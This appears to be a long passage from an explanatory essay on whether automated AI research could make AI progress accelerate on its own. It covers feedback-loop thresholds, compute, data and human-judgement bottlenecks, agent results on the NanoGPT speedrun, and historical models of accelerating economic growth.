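The estimate of how much room for improvement remains is the weakest input. It starts from the assumption that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, while everything a person learns in thirty years takes about 10<sup>24</sup>, so matching human learning would make training about 10,000 times more efficient. It then adds guesses about how much further than the brain AI could go with better data and learning methods. In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

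They measure the outcome in years of AI progress at the recent rate. They assume that software has been doubling every three months and has accounted for half of all progress, with more computing accounting for the rest. Three years of AI progress from software alone therefore requires six years of software progress at that rate, or 24 doublings. The table gives their probabilities. The figures in brackets come from a calculation that is not in their paper. In it, software makes the same immediate jump but then keeps a constant pace, with *r* fixed at 1 and no limit.

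| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% (60%) | about 40% (21%) |
| At least 10 years | about 20% (17%) | about 10% (0%) |

The one-year figures are almost the same with and without acceleration. They mostly reflect the assumed range for the immediate speed-up, since a speed-up of six times or more delivers three years of progress in a year even if nothing accelerates afterwards. The feedback loop has a larger effect on the four-month figures, making short bursts much more likely.

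In the typical case, with every input set to its median, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, speeds up by about a sixth over the first eight doublings, and then slows as *r* falls below 1. It completes about 26 doublings in the first year, equal to just over three years of AI progress. Most people would call that an explosion, but very little of the progress comes from acceleration.

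A new model can take months to train, but this matters less than one might expect because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. In a version of the simulation where training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, the probabilities barely change. Eth and Davidson are more cautious, because shorter runs use up gains that would otherwise have gone into better models, and *r* might not stay above 1 after that loss.

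Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their distinction between an immediate jump and what happens afterwards is the most useful part of the model.

### When people still do part of the work

AI doesn't do all AI research yet, so a condition for full automation can't tell us whether the loop is already sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general one from three elasticities, the first of which is *r*. Progress speeds up without outside help if

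$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *ε*<sub>*C,A*</sub> is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency, and *ε*<sub>*R,C*</sub> is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability. If software improvements raise research effort one for one, their product is 1 and the condition goes back to *r* > 1. If either is low enough, AI progress won't speed itself up. For example, AI could become much more capable without adding much to research effort if a shortage of computing power for experiments held up the work.

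#### The calibration

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of researchers at leading companies and the computing available for experiments. Because efficiency has grown about as fast as the effort put into improving it, *r* is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Across past models, tripling the training compute has added about seven index points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

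Tripling efficiency has taken a tripling of research effort, and it adds seven points of capability. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again without more people or chips. The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort per point, compounded continuously.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is 0.56.

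Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it came from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they use. Research also needs computing, so a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has that weight in research, a fourfold gain for engineers raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

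The 9% estimate may be too low, mainly because it is an average over the whole period. The condition depends on how much the next point adds, which has probably been rising, since the latest models help researchers far more than early ones did. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would have been 15%.

#### How much depends on algorithmic progress

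The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of *r*, which depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates of that rate differ widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold gain a year for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the pretraining gain depends on scale, at 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Two other estimates cover the whole process of making a model, including the later stages of training. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues put that gain at 3.5-fold a year, and in 2026 Ho put it at tenfold. As a simple check, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

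The last column below recalculates the threshold for each estimate, with effort still tripling every year. Only the 15% comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What it covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small runs | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, largest runs | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 15% |
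| 3.5-fold | whole process | 13% |
| 10-fold | whole process | 7% |

At tenfold progress, the threshold drops below the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But a twofold gain in productivity, which may be more accurate, gives only about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. Most combinations of these estimates, but not all, therefore imply that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

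This calculation depends as much on research effort as on progress. If effort also grew tenfold a year, *r* would be back at 1 and the threshold back at 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Settling the question would require both better data on algorithmic progress and published figures for what companies spend on people, experiments and AI labour.

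### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A loop below the threshold can still add substantially to growth. If the three elasticities multiply to 0.56, each gain produces another 0.56 times as large, and the total comes to about 2.3 times the initial gain. If the elasticities stay constant, feedback would in the long run more than double the growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips. Growth would still die down if companies stopped adding more of both.

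Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a theory around this difference. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the *k* that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics, as

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is the boost that a small improvement in AI could give to later research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and release, and *σ* is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 30%, two thirds of the boost survives, and research becomes 25% harder. Then the reproduction number is 0.8, and the effect fades over successive cycles. If companies stopped losing a third of the boost along the way, it would rise to 1.2 with no change in the AI's abilities. Apart from the delay, the condition that it exceed 1 is the same as the condition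 on the three elasticities.

In the basic model, adding money, researchers or chips speeds everything up but doesn't change the reproduction number, because it accelerates both the feedback and the rise in difficulty. Steep growth on a benchmark chart is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since heavy spending alone could produce it. A loop that has only just passed the threshold, meanwhile, can look like ordinary progress for years.

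The delay before an improvement becomes a better research tool limits how fast a lead can grow. However fast research goes, each cycle can multiply a small lead by at most the reproduction number. With six-month cycles, doubling the lead takes at least six months if the reproduction number is 2, and almost two years if it is 1.2. Extra spending can't make the lead grow faster than this unless it also shortens the cycle.

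Burtsev's scenarios show how amplification can start and then end. He places human-level AI halfway between present capability and the limit of current methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way to that limit. Research gets harder as the limit approaches. He assumes that human-level AI would be 24 years away without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. The peak values in the second column follow from his equations.

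| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, feedback never amplifies itself, but it still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third, the reproduction number passes 1 only briefly and drops below it again well before human-level AI, but the lead gained in that time persists. Even the strongest feedback fades near the limit, though both milestones have passed by then. Nobody has measured the strength of feedback or the position of the limit, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The order of events is more informative than the dates. A burst of amplification can come before or after human-level AI, and a new method that raises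 the limit could start another.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a burst could also end because AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient only about halves the total computing needed, and any large savings after that must come from the other process. AI may be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, but some of these can yield only small gains. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

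The reproduction number can also differ between one company and a whole industry. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, but every improvement at one also produces 0.3 of an improvement at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the two laboratories, so together they amplify progress even though neither would alone. A company that measured only its own loop would miss the amplification across the industry.

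### Automation without acceleration

These models don't support Good's inference that automated research leads to an explosion. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast overnight, so that a doubling takes eleven days instead of three months. If *r* is 0.8 and doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, progress starts to slow at once and returns to its old pace after about 14 months. Software has improved 4,000-fold by then, but the only acceleration was the initial jump from automation.

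Acceleration can also begin before full automation. If *r* is 3, progress accelerates when a 1% improvement in software adds a little over a third of a percent to research effort, which AI could do while people still did much of the work. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore notice the acceleration too late, or prepare for an acceleration that never comes.

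## What could hold the loop back: compute, experiments, data and people

If a job takes ten days and a machine learns to do nine days' worth of it instantly, the job still takes a day. That is ten times faster, but no further improvement to the machine's part will help. This is Amdahl's law, which the engineer Gene Amdahl formulated for computers in the 1960s, and it holds for any process in which every step has to happen. AI research has several steps that faster thinking doesn't obviously shorten, including running experiments, training each new model, finding data and deciding which problems are worth working on.

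The law is too pessimistic when people can reorganise the work. Researchers with a lot of time and few chips can plan their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and drop the unpromising ones early. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how much this helps. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer shifts the mix of two inputs towards one when the relative price of the other rises by 1%.

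### How far thinking can replace experiments

The usual formula combines experimental compute, *E*, with thinking by people or machines, *L*, into a single research input, *F*. With equal weights it is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so the term with *L* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. The remaining term caps research input at 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup> times its old level. The table shows how much research input rises when the amount of thinking grows but compute stays fixed.

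| *σ* | Twice the thinking | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | just under 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 1.39× | 2.7× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case in which *σ* is about 0.83 and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no such cap because it used the formula for *σ* = 1.

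Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for AI that does all the research on fixed hardware. If *σ* is above 1, thinking can substitute for experiments, and progress accelerates if *r* exceeds 1, the familiar condition. If *σ* is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so progress can accelerate without end only if *β* is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. But if *β* were negative, a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough for an explosion, which is implausible given the record of falling research productivity.

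Even if research input has a ceiling, software can improve greatly in a short time. Suppose software doubles every three months at first, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5. A thousandfold improvement takes 22 years if research input stays at its old level, but less than 17 months if it is sixteen times that level, the most that *σ* = 0.8 allows.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* from how much compute and research labor AI companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies raised compute per researcher by more than 1% for each 1% fall in its relative price, the two inputs are substitutes and *σ* is above 1. The data cover 27 company-years across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

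The answer depends on what counts as an experimental input. If it is the amount of compute, the estimated *σ* is 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely. But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure the input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives a *σ* of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

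Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second regression, so the very close fit is weak evidence that the regression is correctly specified. With a different way of pricing compute, the first estimate falls to 0.89, a value that would cap research input at a little over 300 times its old level. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right.

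Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents in place of staff to save money. They also suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

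The survey might not narrow down *σ* much, because doubling labour raises research input by 39% at *σ* = 0.8 and 41% at *σ* = 1, and no manager could judge so small a difference. Questions about extreme cases would be more informative. By the same formula, a team with a hundredth of its usual compute would keep 10% of its research input at *σ* = 1, but only 5% at 0.8 and 2% at 0.5.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

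Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A gain that lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers may also let them run twice as many of last year's experiments. Both inputs then grow together, and the condition for acceleration no longer depends on *σ*. Eth and Davidson rely on this reply, and they point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

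Efficiency gains ease the limit on experiments only if last year's experiments are still useful. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest training run, an efficiency gain makes both the experiment and the training run more powerful, but researchers can't run any more experiments than before. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends on how much they can learn from small runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many on the same chips. A constant advantage of this kind wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating could remove the bottleneck.

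Small runs have produced at least one idea that works at large scale. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In October 2024 a contestant introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting those numbers, which cut the training time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that the developers of Kimi K2 later used Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many. One success can't show how often ideas from small runs work at large scale, since people forget the ones that didn't.

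Davidson adds that growing compute hasn't increased the number of frontier-sized experiments, because the frontier has grown too. This is a problem for the estimate near zero. If the number of such experiments stayed flat and extra thinking was useless without more of them, then AI companies wasted nearly all the researchers they hired as they doubled or tripled their staff each year. More likely, researchers partly made up for the lack of additional large experiments, for example by learning more from small ones. It is unknown how much machines could compensate in this way.

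### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the most important algorithms look unimpressive in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find which inventions were responsible, they removed them one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. Combined, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, well short of the 21.7 times they would have given if their separate effects had multiplied. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

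Most of the rest seems to come from inventions whose benefit grows with compute. The largest was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The gain from switching to early transformers is 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data adds a factor of 3.7, also mostly at large scale. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

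These are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The total explained gain is 3,360-fold, but the original estimate is 6.5 times as large.

Scale matters for the feedback loop because efficiency gains of this kind stop growing when compute does. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one today, and would be 20 times as efficient in training runs ten times larger. A developer who keeps scaling up will record further algorithmic progress without inventing anything, while one with fixed compute will stay at 10. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues find that one recent type of transformer gains 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

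If training compute stopped growing, developers would therefore miss the larger gains that their existing algorithms would bring at greater scale, and they would find it harder to recognise new algorithms that work better only at that scale. Some of these might even look worse than existing methods in every test developers could run. Estimates of *r* based on past progress would be too optimistic for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, which is why Davidson and Houlden adjusted theirs downwards.

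Cunningham and colleagues offer a good reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute gave them a reason to look. With fixed compute, they would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. They would have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do, and AI researchers on fixed hardware could do the same.

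The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since the contest fixes both the chips and the standard the model must reach. In an April note, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. But ideas first invented in the contest contributed only a factor of 1.6 to that speed-up, compared with 6.7 from ideas taken directly from outside and about three from adapted ideas. Much of the speed-up also came from using the chips better, without reducing the number of calculations. According to two estimates that METR cites, the calculations needed for this task have fallen 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019. So there has been progress at a fixed small scale, but it is slower than most estimates for large models.

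### The time training takes

Months-long training runs needn't limit the loop to a few generations a year, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Suppose the first run takes three months and each generation finds a fourfold efficiency gain, or two doublings. A developer could use both doublings to train a more capable model for another three months, or use one to halve the training time and the other to double the effective compute. With the second option, the runs would take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and would all fit into six months. Each step in capability would be smaller, though, and the runs can't keep getting shorter forever because training consists of many updates that have to happen in order.

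Neither improving a model after its main training nor making it run more efficiently requires training a new one from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues treat more efficient inference as a second feedback loop, in which it allows more AI researchers to run and they find further efficiencies. This loop adds to the first, so the two together could sustain acceleration even when the first is too weak to do so alone. Training time therefore seems to slow the loop rather than stop it, provided enough good ideas remain to fill the shorter cycles.

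### Data

Thinking can't always replace information about the world. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, models improved mainly because developers filtered their training text better and paid for large amounts of specialised data for the later stages of training. If that is right, more AI researchers would speed up progress only as far as they could also obtain better data.

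The size of the effect is unclear. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the makers of one carefully filtered dataset claim a tenfold gain. A factor of three is small compared with a total gain in the thousands, but it covers only pretraining and is weak evidence about recent models, for which companies bought or built much more specialised data. Other researchers believe most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make data less of a constraint over time.

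Synthetic data, which AI systems produce, is the obvious way around a data shortage. It should work best where a computer can check the result. For example, a model can attempt a million programming problems, and the developer can keep the solutions that pass the tests and train the next model on them. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost. But they expect developers to be able to expand and partly automate the supply of data for later training, including the practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

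Nobody can check a business strategy or a theory of consciousness that way. AI could therefore improve very fast at optimising code and algorithms while a lack of data still holds back its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would satisfy the mathematical condition for a feedback loop, since the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, but it wouldn't produce Good's ultraintelligent machine.

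### Human judgement

People still choose most research problems and decide which results to trust. If AI can't do this, the time people take will limit how fast research can go, even if AI speeds up everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do, where doing more of one task doesn't easily make up for doing less of another. In this model, making AI cheaper to run increases the effort on tasks it can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that require people.

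In the simple case of Amdahl's law, a human share of 10% limits the speed-up to tenfold. If every doubling of AI technology halves the human share, the limit rises to 20 times, then 40, and keeps pace with the technology. If the share stays at 10%, the limit stays at ten however many copies of the AI are running. (The model deliberately leaves out shortages of experimental compute, so it covers only this one bottleneck.)

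Some evidence suggests that the human share of the work is shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and picking the better of two next steps is easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year. An independent study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

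### Growth spurts and low-hanging fruit

AI is unlikely to get better at every part of research at once, so the loop may run in spurts. In the earlier example, two training processes each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. The first doubling of that process's efficiency improves the whole by 33%. The next three add 20%, 11% and 6%. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Someone who measured only the first doubling would greatly overestimate the gains from the loop.

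Cunningham and Shetty apply similar reasoning to ideas. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where *x<sub>H</sub>* and *x<sub>A</sub>* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r<sub>H</sub>* and *r<sub>A</sub>* are the rates at which each finds apples it can reach. People can reach all of them, so spending on people reduces both terms, while spending on agents reduces only the first.

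Suppose agents can find at most 30% of the possible improvements to an algorithm, but find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that $10,000 spent on people finds 63% of whatever improvements remain. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on agents and the rest on people. The agents find 22% of the improvements, which would have cost about $2,500 with people. After that, people find more per dollar. If the project used only agents, it would fall behind one that used only people at a budget of about $3,400, because agents can't get past 30%.

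The agents produce a single jump in progress but don't change the pace of later human progress, because each further dollar spent on people still removes the same percentage of the remaining room for improvement. A second run of the same agent finds little, because the first run already found the improvements it could reach. Models that treat AI as a multiplier of human effort, or as extra researchers, leave out this effect and predict a lasting acceleration.

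Each more capable generation of agents can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, leading to further progress. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that this process sustains itself if each generation, without human help, improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find. Their model probably understates what AI contributes, because it leaves out AI that assists people and assumes that human discoveries don't open up new easy improvements for agents, which they admit is false.

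Evidence from actual optimisation work mostly fits the picture. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by around 11%. He called them real improvements he had missed, but not groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT contest, four of the 77 records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent, and METR classed none of them as deep. One agent did find that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. METR cautions that the four look much like randomly chosen recent human records, so they can't show that agents' improvements are shallower than people's.

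In July, METR (2026) tested the idea more directly by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. Interviews with two leading NanoGPT contestants suggested that a further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then let several models try to improve the March 2026 record and spent more than $10,000 on the runs. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress, but no model's horizon exceeded about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of little more than 1%. For comparison, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000.

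In this contest, the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, even though the model trains in under two minutes, but METR thinks its agents used the chips wastefully and that a cheaper set-up probably wouldn't have raised the best speed-up they reached. The test covered only agents working alone and left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. If the apple-picking model is right, newer models like these should start with a fresh jump on the same problem. The size of that jump compared with the last would be better evidence about the loop than any single horizon.

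## Whether the whole economy could accelerate

For most of history, the economy seems to have run on a loop much like the one now proposed for AI research. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food kept more people alive. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled this loop and tested the model on a million years of population estimates.

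His model makes two assumptions. One, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person has fallen back to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. The other is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people, *N*, and so is the growth rate of population:

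$$\frac{dN}{dt} = k\,N^{2}$$

This is the hyperbolic case *p* = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.52% a year for every billion people alive, and differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If this rule had held from 1960, when there were 3.02 billion people, population would have become infinite in 2023.

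Falling research productivity weakens this loop but doesn't necessarily break it. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If land accounts for a third of output, the growth rate of population *N* is still proportional to *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, because the extra people more than make up for research getting harder.

### What the long-run data show

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues developed the 1960 model that predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Their formula resembles Kremer's, with population almost exactly proportional to 1/(2026.87 − *t*), where *t* is the year. The real population stayed somewhat ahead of the formula until the early 1990s, then fell behind. The formula gave 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 205 billion for the start of 2026, when there were a little over 8 billion.

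Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from one another. Around 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, and their levels of technology followed the same order. Tasmania had about as many people per square kilometre as Australia, but less than 1% of the land, and its technology was the simplest of the four. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This supports the idea that larger populations invent more, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

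*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to output instead of population. It described two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. World output now doubles roughly every 15 to 20 years, so another hundredfold jump in the growth rate would cut the doubling time to about two months. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. That caution is fair because three modes give just two transitions to learn from.

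In a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. The curve's median path becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look, not as a forecast.

The early population and output figures are weak evidence because nobody measured either at the time. The output figures are especially weak because they are derived from population estimates, so they are not an independent check on the population data. According to Hanson (2000), the economist Brad De Long inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relation between the two that seems to hold for about 1850 to 1950.

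Kremer found that population grew faster when it was larger, and he had a good argument that random errors in the population estimates did not create this pattern. If an estimate is too low, population at that date looks small and the growth that follows looks fast, which is the opposite of what he found. But the growth in his own table is uneven: population grew by 0.12% a year in the thousand years before AD 1 and by only 0.04% a year in the thousand years after, when there were many more people.

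Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* tested and rejected the idea that the growth rate had been proportional to output. Roodman replied that strict proportionality is only one case. If the growth rate rises with the square root of output, each doubling still takes only 0.71 times as long as the last, and projected output still becomes infinite at a finite date. The data show that growth is much faster now than ten thousand years ago, but we can't tell from them whether it sped up smoothly or in a few jumps. A smooth acceleration would suggest that a feedback loop was always at work, while each jump could have had a separate cause.

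### How the loop broke, and how machines could restore it

The loop broke because richer people chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, whereas Kremer's rule would give more than 4% at today's population. Galor and Weil (1998), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, modelled the change in three phases. At first, population growth absorbed all the gains from better technology. Then both population and income rose, and finally birth rates fell while income per person kept rising.

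Machine workers could restore the link, because companies can use output to build them. A company with more revenue can buy more chips and run more AI workers. Unlike people, these workers don't take twenty years to grow up, and rising wealth doesn't reduce their supply the way it lowers birth rates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise says that falling birth rates limit growth as long as it depends on people, but that this may change if machines can substitute for them.

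Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled how automation could affect growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If machines do all production while technology improves at a fixed rate, the growth rate of output rises without limit but never becomes infinite. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite at a finite date. But if some essential tasks still need people, the growth rate can stay constant even when nearly all tasks are automated.

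#### Returns to scale in numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked how much machines would have to contribute for growth to accelerate. In their model, output is

$$Y = A\,K^{b}$$

*A* is the level of technology, and *K* is everything that investment can add to, including machine workers once they exist. The exponent *b* is the percentage rise in output from 1% more *K*. Doubling *K* multiplies output by 2<sup>*b*</sup>, and doubling cumulative research effort multiplies it by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, so doubling both multiplies it by 2<sup>*r*+*b*</sup>. Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, which requires *r* + *b* to be above 1. The whole-economy estimate of *r* is 0.32, so *b* would have to be above 0.68.

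| *b* | Output after doubling all inputs | Length of each doubling of inputs, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (people still do all the work) | 1.59× | 1.26 |
| 0.68 | 2× | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.17× | 0.92 |
| 1 (machines can replace people everywhere) | 2.50× | 0.80 |

The last column assumes that a fixed share of output goes into investment and research. Even in the bottom row, if the first doubling takes 20 years, all the doublings together take a century. Increasing returns therefore speed growth up over time, but it can still start slowly.

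Samuel Hammond objects in his FAI essay that this kind of model is too sensitive to the exact value of *b*. If *b* is slightly below 1, growth from accumulation alone eventually dies out, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite. This is a serious problem for a model without research, but when research is added, growth accelerates whenever *b* is above 0.68. That threshold depends on *r* staying at 0.32, and Hammond expects *r* to fall towards zero. If it did, *b* = 1 would give exponential growth without acceleration.

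#### What a machine worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu also have an argument that doesn't need increasing returns or any progress in technology. If machine workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow very fast simply by building more of them. In their model, the growth rate is

$$g = 0.3\,s\left(\frac{150{,}000}{c}\right)^{0.7}$$

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, and *c* is the cost in dollars of a machine that does one person's work. Using an estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of AI chips in 2023, they put *c* at $15,000. With a saving rate of 20%, growth is then 30% a year, which is their threshold for explosive growth and about ten times the recent rate.

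The result is very sensitive to *c*. Growth is 6% a year at $150,000 per worker and 1.2% at $1.5 million. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the calculation can't show that growth of 30% is likely.

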